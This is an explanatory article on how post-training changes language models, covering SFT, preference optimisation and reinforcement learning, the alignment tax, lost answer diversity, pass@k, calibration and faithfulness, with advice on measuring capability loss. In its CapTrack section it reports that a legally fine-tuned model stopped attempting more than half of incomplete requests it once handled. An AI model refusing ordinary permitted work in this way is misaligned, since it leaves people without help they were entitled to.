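# Tuning a language model's behaviour without losing capability

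## What post-training does and what counts as losing capability

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse certain requests and keep a certain tone. It can also make the model worse at things it could already do, such as translating or answering questions about a passage. Researchers call that drop the alignment tax. Measuring it takes care, because a lower score may mean that the model has lost an ability or only that it now answers differently.

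A pretrained model, or base model, predicts text. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights so that it assigns a high probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. This objective does not favour answering a question over rambling on from it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, also named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

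### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text. The model learns to reproduce, token by token, example answers to the kind of request it will receive in use. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the whole post-training procedure widely known, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labelers. As Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, SFT scores single tokens, so the model learns qualities of a whole answer, such as truthfulness, only as far as the examples contain them. Ouyang's team found a mismatch between token scores and people's ratings. By the token measure, their SFT models began to overfit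 after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving with further passes.

Preference optimisation works from comparisons instead. Labelers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs of a better and a worse answer. From such pairs a developer can train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score $r$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

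$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Preference labels are noisy, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models picked the preferred answer in 69.6% of comparisons by labelers whose judgements were not in the training data.

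Reinforcement learning then uses the score to train the model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal by training directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics or code, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that tests whether they are right. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO estimates the baseline from the group's scores, so it doesn't need a critic, a second network that would otherwise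 make that estimate and is typically as large as the model itself.

Methods also differ in whose answers the model learns from. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just written. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning works this way. The current model answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores that answer, and the weights change before the next batch. Off-policy training uses answers from elsewhere. The standard example is DPO on a fixed file of preference pairs, because the model writes nothing during training. The distinction can blur when the pairs come from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was when training began, which is the source Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prefer in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The answers are then the model's own at the first step, but they become less representative of what it would write as it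 changes.

### Reward against distance

Most preference methods share one objective. Rafailov and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved. To compute it, take the answers that the tuned model writes, work out for each the logarithm of how much likelier it is under the tuned model than under the reference, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two models with identical probabilities are 0 nats apart.

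The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a reference model gives a curt reply 90% of the time and a friendly one 10%, and the friendly one scores one point more. With β at 1, the solution gives the friendly reply 23% of the time, and the model moves 0.07 nats from the reference. With β at 0.5, the friendly reply's share rises to 45%. With β at 0.1, it reaches 99.96%, and the model moves 2.3 nats. β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat of movement, so a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The solution depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling the rewards has the same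 effect as halving β, and a β that suited one reward model may not suit another.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior, the reward is evidence, and the solution is the updated belief. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows that the KL term follows mathematically from looking for the model closest to that updated distribution, so on this reading it is not a separate addition to reward maximisation.

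The solution only reweights the reference model's answers. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, and one that starts a billion times less likely than another needs a reward about 21β higher to become equally likely. This fits a common view that post-training draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT this way, on the grounds that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert thinks the view is likely to hold only for light post-training recipes. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 used about 5% as many GPU hours as the pretraining of its base model, and developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning considerably. Even if post-training only draws out existing abilities,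 making some answers more likely must make others less likely, because probabilities sum to one. An ability can then all but disappear from the model's answers while the weights still support it.

The KL term is a limited safeguard against losing capability. Rafailov and colleagues use it to keep the model where the reward model's scores are still accurate (pushing past that point is overoptimisation) and to prevent collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither purpose is to protect other skills. The term is also averaged over the training prompts only, so a model trained on customer-service questions could stay close to its reference on those and drift a long way on French translation without increasing the penalty.

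### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI ran into something like this with InstructGPT. The starting point was GPT-3, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the tuned 175-billion model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. On several public benchmarks, however, scores fell. Ouyang and colleagues then changed the recipe. Alongside each reinforcement learning update they trained the model on text from GPT-3's original pretraining data, which adds a term to the objective:

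$$+\;\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

They set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests common-sense completion. "With examples" means the prompt contained a few solved cases.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | Reinforcement learning | Same, with pretraining text |
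|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With examples in the prompt, mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and most of that lost on translation. Without examples, it recovered very little of the performance lost on DROP. It made little difference to labelers' preferences. Strengthening the KL penalty was less effective. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The team concluded that the recovery depended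 on the pretraining data itself. This would be expected if the penalty applies only to prompts in the training set.

The sizes of these losses don't carry over to current models. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and developers now post-train much stronger models on other data, with far more reinforcement learning. But people still use the term Ouyang and colleagues used for the drop, "alignment tax". Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

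Today's definition is a subtraction. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, average a model's scores $c_k$ over $K$ general benchmarks, before and after tuning:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi_{\text{before}}) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi_{\text{after}})$$

A positive number means a loss, and a negative number means a gain. The result depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Kim and colleagues use the reference model, whereas Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the pretrained model. In the HellaSwag row, the model trained with reinforcement learning scores 1.8 points higher than the SFT model but 3.2 points lower than GPT-3. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses the term more broadly, to include the labour and delay that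 alignment involves. It also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. By this measure, the tax is 100% if a tuned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match its old score.

An average loss across tasks can hide large differences between them. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), DPO lowered one model's score by 0.55 points on an extraction task, which is too little to detect, by 3.52 on a task with JSON output, and by 30.16 on a routing task. The mean loss, 11.4 points, is not close to any of the three. Losses tended to be larger on tasks whose answer format was a poorer match for the preference data, but three tasks are only weak evidence of a pattern.

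A benchmark that allows one try per question can miss a loss of capability. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three benchmarks of tool use, with up to 128 tries at each task. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B was far more reliable. It solved 26% of tasks on every try, while the base model solved none on every try. But the share of tasks never solved rose from 12.4% for the base model to 44.0% for the post-trained one. A single-try average shows only the improvement. The size of the gap depends on the set-up, because the base models had a helpful system prompt and lenient parsing, while the post-trained models, which did worse with that help, used each benchmark's default.

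### Erased, hidden or marked wrong

A benchmark score can fall because knowledge has been erased, meaning the weights no longer support the right answer and no prompt will bring it back. It can also fall because an ability has been suppressed, so that it remains but no longer appears by default, or because the model answers as well as before in a style that the scorer counts as failure. Capability usually means what a model can do when prompted well, so only erasure is a true loss of capability. Papers use different terms for these losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "alignment tax" for suppressed abilities and calls erasure "forgetting", while Kim and colleagues call the whole benchmark drop "catastrophic forgetting".

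The DROP scores above show that a single score can overstate the loss of capability. After SFT alone, GPT-3's score without examples fell from 27.53 to 15.79. But with four solved passages in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3 under the same conditions, so SFT had not erased the skill.

Post-training may not even have hidden the capability. Ouyang and colleagues cut each answer off at the first line break and scored it by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and a short target. One of their sample questions asks which age group was the second largest, and the target is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44" is right but gets about half marks. Worked examples in the prompt show a model both how to do the task and how short to be, so the recovery on DROP could mean that the examples brought back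 a hidden capability or only that they shortened the answers. Telling these apart takes further tests. If only the length changed, a person reading the longer reply loses nothing, but a program that expects just the three-word answer will fail on it.

Format can also distort the comparison in the other direction. Oh and colleagues report results for eight of their base models on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software tools. The system prompt and lenient parsing raised average success on one try from 5.6% to 15.6%, and success within 32 tries from 15.2% to 49.1%, without changing any weights. Anyone who tested those models only under the strict format would have credited post-training with abilities that the base models already had.

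## Deciding what to protect: the losses tuning can cause

A developer can protect only the abilities that someone thought to measure. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 earlier studies of forgetting and found that nine measured knowledge, while none measured tool use, citations or work with long documents. They also trained Qwen 3 Next 80B, an open model from Alibaba with 80 billion parameters, on legal data. The tuned model would have passed the usual checks. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose by 0.4%, and its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, rose by 0.7%. But its performance across languages fell by 16.4%, a loss that a firm with foreign clients would notice, though one that works only in English might never do so.

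### Abilities, defaults and execution

CapTrack is a collection of 28 existing benchmarks, cut down to about 19,300 samples and sorted into three groups. The "can" group covers what a model can do when prompted ideally: knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, faithfulness to a source, and coping with changes of wording, subject or language. The "will" group covers what it does by default, such as whether it attempts a request and how long its answers are. The "how" group covers execution, including output formats, tool calls, citations and keeping to what was agreed earlier in a conversation. Each result is a percentage change from the same model before tuning, so −10% could mean a fall from 50 to 45.

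The team tuned seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, for law and for medicine. All seven were already instruction-tuned, so the results show what happens when a company adapts a finished model and exclude any capability lost in the original post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which the team calls instruction fine-tuning, used 60,000 examples, half of them from the target field. DPO used 126,000 preference examples, 40% of them from the field. The table gives some of the losses after instruction fine-tuning on legal data, averaged across the model sizes in each family.

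| Group | What got worse | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Can | Knowledge, mathematics and code | Gemma −11.3% |
| Can | Reasoning | Llama −8.2% |
| Can | Performance across languages | Llama −29.4% |
| Will | Attempting tasks with incomplete instructions | Gemma −54.9% |
| Will | Covering the relevant information | Gemma −18.5% |
| Will | Length of answers | Gemma −39.3% |
| How | Following instructions | Llama −13.5% |
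| How | Consistency over several turns | Llama −16.6% |
| How | Producing the required format | Llama −9.2% |

Not all of these are damage. A legal publisher may want shorter answers with fewer bullet points, and CapTrack counts both changes as forgetting. Refusing more than half of the incomplete requests that it used to attempt is harder to defend, although a prompt might bring the old habit back. (Safety training and a warmer tone bring costs of their own.)

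The pattern also differs between model families. Qwen models kept most of their knowledge and habits but lost some multilingual performance, while Gemma's was almost unaffected. Size did not consistently predict the damage. So a developer can't safely assume that their model will have the same losses as another, even a larger one from the same family.

Instruction tuning did far more harm than DPO. It lowered performance by 12.66% on average, while DPO lowered it by 2.71% when rerun under matched training conditions to rule out the choice of data as the explanation. With its original data, DPO's average loss was 2.43%. These averages measure only losses, and a method that changes a model less will usually cause less forgetting, so they don't show which method teaches a model law better. DPO also lowered performance across languages by about 9%, and Llama's score on the test of refusing unsafe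 requests fell by 7.1%. Applying DPO after instruction tuning repaired some of the damage, shrinking Llama's loss in following instructions from 13.5% to 1.7%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, tested on medium-sized models, caused average losses similar to DPO's, but some models got noticeably worse at execution.

When the team replaced the legal mixture with general post-training data from Tülu 3, some losses shrank and others grew, so legal text was not the cause either. Two ways of restraining the tuning reduced forgetting, but neither avoided the losses while keeping the legal gains. The first was LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The smaller the matrices, the less the models forgot and the less they improved on legal tasks. The second was merging the tuned weights with the original ones, which produced the same trade-off depending on the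 tuned model's share of the merge. The team tested this only on medium-sized models after instruction tuning.

CapTrack has no category for how varied a model's answers are, or for whether its confidence is justified. Tuning can damage both.

### Fewer different answers

Some narrowing follows from the objective that most preference methods share. In its exact solution, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers depends on their reward gap and on β, the strength of the KL penalty:

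$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one scores 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1 the exponential is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the tuned model gives the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. At β = 0.05 it is $e^4$, or about 55, and the share rises to 98%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that only 55% of people prefer that answer, so the tuned model exaggerates a slight preference. Its share would match people's only at β = 1.

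*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how narrow real models' answers are. It put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, converted every answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and measured how similar the embeddings were. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models wrote the same one, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

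A similarity score above 0.8 is weaker evidence that two answers share an idea than it seems, because answering the same question makes texts similar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. This explains only part of the original study's effect, since its pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

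The critics also dispute the study's best-known example, the claim that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers from 15 models, they found that 80.5% used a river, compared with 90.2% of the original answers. The rest used many different images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. This corrects the two-cluster description, but most answers still used the same metaphor.

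Neither study compares models with their own base versions, so neither shows how much of the sameness comes from post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made this comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

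| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the narrowing in the Think version came from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces written by two other models. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model did little harm. But these results don't show how much diversity each method would remove in other settings. The Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned checkpoint and regained some diversity when trained on more varied sources, and DPO had little diversity left to remove from a model that had already narrowed.

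Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 83.4% remained on IFEval, a test of instruction following. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The tuning therefore helps a user who wants one good story but hurts one who wants twenty different ideas.

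It isn't clear how much of the lost variety a user can restore. Stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered restored none, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that inference-time changes alone can't solve the problem. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raises measured diversity. It therefore makes sense to measure variety with the prompts the product will use.

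### Success in many attempts

Variety has a direct use where a program can check answers, because the model can try repeatedly until one attempt passes. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each try,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model might solve one problem 50% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%, average success on one try rises from 26% to 45%. With 128 tries, the model is almost certain to solve the easier problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the harder one at least once drops from 92% to 12%.

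In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers with the models they started from. The trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but the starting models solved more as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. Raising the sampling temperature to restore randomness did not close the gap, and adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much lower. The team concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did expand the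 range of problems a model could solve.

One reply is that pass@k gives full credit for lucky answers, since a model with enough tries can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

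Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest questions that the models solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the same crossover in code, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing every test.

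Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what it means. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training usually samples eight answers per problem. If one is right, the model's success rate is about one in eight, which already makes pass@256 practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can concentrate probability on a few solutions.

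Chen's team also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the average hid the gains. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks tested.

That last result is surprising, because these problems have no correct answers to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this lack of correct answers as the reason standard training struggles to move beyond the base model. Chen's version penalised every wrong answer, even when all eight were wrong. Making familiar mistakes less likely leaves more probability for other answers, including the right one.

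*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts, plausibly, that the losses fall mainly on borderline problems, which the base model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, eight samples will all be wrong 85% of the time, so training can settle on a wrong approach before the right one turns up.

A problem that looks newly solved after training may not be a real gain. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, at eight tries per problem. Yang counted a problem as new only if the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, then subtracted the reverse cases to allow for chance. The net gain was at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the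 solutions. Under tight token limits, much of the apparent improvement came from finishing answers within the limit. Eight tries are too few to test the losses that Yue's team saw at 128 or more, but the study gives good reason to distrust lists of newly solved problems.

There is fairly strong evidence that common training recipes can reduce success at large $k$, but much weaker evidence on whether reinforcement learning can teach new reasoning. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they can't show what much longer training does in the largest models. Yang cites a report that prolonged training does expand the set of problems a model can solve.

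A chatbot that gives one answer needs good pass@1. If a system writes 100 programs and runs tests on them, it also needs good pass@100, and its developer should measure performance at 100 tries. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that the benefit of extra tries depends on the task. Going from 8 to 64 answers revealed almost no new kinds of solution in one mathematical domain, but about 0.4 to 1.0 more per prompt in a planning domain.

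### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its confidence implies: of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

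$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. A model that is always 90% confident and right half the time has an error of 0.4.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 made the loss of calibration from post-training widely known by comparing the model before and after. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the general finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and training on human preferences harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

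More recent open models show the same thing on a larger scale. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base models with the instruction-tuned versions their developers released. These are some of the paper's results on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
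| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy moved by at most two points in these four models, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen almost no change. If the tuned Gemma-3-27B errs only towards overconfidence, its confidence must average about 96%, though it answers fewer than half the questions correctly. Hu and colleagues saw average confidence jump from around 40% to over 90% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They recovered much of the lost calibration by averaging the weights from before and after tuning.

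A simple reward for right answers encourages overconfidence. Suppose a model correctly gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. If it picks each with those probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is no more likely to be true than before. Pretraining has the opposite incentive, since a model that puts 100% on A is penalised heavily whenever the text contains B instead. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning on checkable answers takes no explicit account of calibration and can degrade it severely. Many benchmarks add to the problem by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

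Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a basic mechanism of miscalibration and proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. So a calibration test should use the format in which the model will run. Calibration matters most to developers who act on the model's confidence, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a person, because an overconfident model will send too few.

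### Perception and faithfulness to sources

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can also erode skills that need little reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on visual reasoning problems alone, without a KL penalty. Its score on LISA, a test of marking the part of an image that a text describes, fell from 65.13 to 57.58, dropping below the base model's score after about 100 training steps. Its score on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, rose from 26.29 to 40.74.

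Scores improved on seven of the nine benchmarks in the comparison, and the only other loss was about one point on reading text in images.

The loss on LISA was also avoidable. When the team mixed perception tasks into the training, the LISA score stayed at about 65. Their own method, RECAP, also shifts weight during training towards objectives that are still improving or unstable, and away from ones that have levelled off, such as using the right answer format. It scored 67.24 on LISA and 40.83 on MathVerse, where it slightly beat the reasoning-only model.

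Phan and colleagues report that released reasoning models also lose faithfulness, meaning that their answers stick less closely to the material supplied. Their nine benchmarks test perception and reasoning, not faithfulness, but *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives figures for a medical system that retrieves evidence before it answers. When its developers rewarded only correct final answers, the rating for correctness rose by 0.60, but the rating for factual support fell by 0.43. The composite score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, because it averaged factual support with correctness, relevance and consistency, which all improved. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and left correctness almost unchanged, at 4.35 against 4.38.

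Checking final answers may not be enough, because a model can reach a correct answer through steps that the source text doesn't support. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) finds that small reasoning models contradict or go beyond a source text more often in their reasoning than in their answers.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning makes models fabricate more in general. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports more false or fabricated statements after training that rewards only the outcome. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes two studies of such errors. In one, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced them, while either stage alone tended to increase them. In the other, reinforcement learning often increased them even after fine-tuning. CapTrack found only minor losses of faithfulness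 after instruction tuning and DPO. The risk seems to depend on the whole training recipe, so a developer whose product answers from documents should score whether the source supports an answer separately from whether the answer is correct.

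## Setting the test for capability loss before training

A developer should decide how to measure capability loss before training starts, because anyone who has already seen the results can pick a test that the tuned model passes. The first step is to record how the untuned model performs, using the same prompts, decoding settings and scoring rules that will be used for the tuned model. The developer should then choose tasks that call for written answers as well as multiple choice. The last step before training is to decide how large a loss would be acceptable, then work out how many questions and training runs are needed to rule out a larger one.

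Published claims rarely meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, whose weights take up fewer bits, performs about as well as the original. None of the sources had stated in advance what difference would count as negligible, and none released the question-by-question results needed to check the claim. The same statistics apply to tuning, because in both cases a developer compares a changed model with the original.

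### Freezing the baseline

The baseline is the model just before the planned training. Besides the weights, the developer needs to keep the exact prompts, the sampling temperature, the limit on answer length and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these can change a score even when the model's ability stays the same.

The format of a prompt can make a model seem to have lost capability when it hasn't. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 models with the versions they came from. Models with extra pretraining on code or mathematics seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested in a chat format without examples. A coding model might answer a question about a US president and then add code, with the answer somewhere inside it. When the prompt included a few solved examples, much of the apparent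 forgetting went away. A developer who starts from an instruction-tuned model can use identical prompts before and after training. With a base model, it is safer to test both the original and the trained version with and without examples.

The scoring rule can distort results even more. Singh rescored the same output with a different rule for extracting the final answer, and one model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

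*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* nearly reported a collapse in capability because its scorer counted differences in format as errors. In one of its tasks, a model reads a synthetic passage in the style of a company's financial filing and returns the company's stock symbol, the section and the date. Partway through DPO training, accuracy under exact matching was 61.6%, averaged over eight training runs. But many of the answers marked wrong gave the section as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When the scorer treated the two as the same, accuracy was 98.8%. The problem appeared first in a pilot run, so the author could fix the rule before the main runs began. Counting wrong content and wrong format separately avoids this mistake.

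The developer should also save each question's result under a permanent identifier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for 5,000 problems in each of its experimental conditions but didn't link them across conditions. That ruled out the more sensitive paired tests described below, which would have needed no further model calls.

Finally, it helps to run the baseline twice, because some answers change between identical runs. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) repeated the same evaluation of Llama 3.1 8B with the same command, and 1.3% of answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%, and on one task a change of hardware moved accuracy by 0.53 points. The cause is rounding error in low-precision arithmetic, which can alter an answer even at temperature zero. Changes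 at this rate after tuning are not evidence that the tuning had an effect.

### Choosing the tasks

CapTrack's list of abilities, defaults and execution skills, cut down to what the product needs, is a good place to start. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but they only require a model to pick an option, so they can miss failures in writing the answer out. In the routing task in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, for example, the model had to reply with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. Midway through training, about 20% of its replies were not valid labels, and many of these were invented labels in the same style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. A test that compared only the probabilities of the five real labels could not have detected these invalid replies.

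Some written answers need a judge, usually another language model, to grade them. The judge is part of the scorer, so its version and instructions must stay fixed too. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so it is worth recording a dated version.

Even when the judge is kept fixed, the result may depend on which judge was chosen. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compared exam questions written by AI with questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and checked whether their ratings were equivalent on several criteria. The ratings were never equivalent on ten criteria, and on six others the result depended on the judge or on how the analysis grouped the questions. This is one study of one kind of text, but it is reason enough to use a second judge and have people check a sample of the grades.

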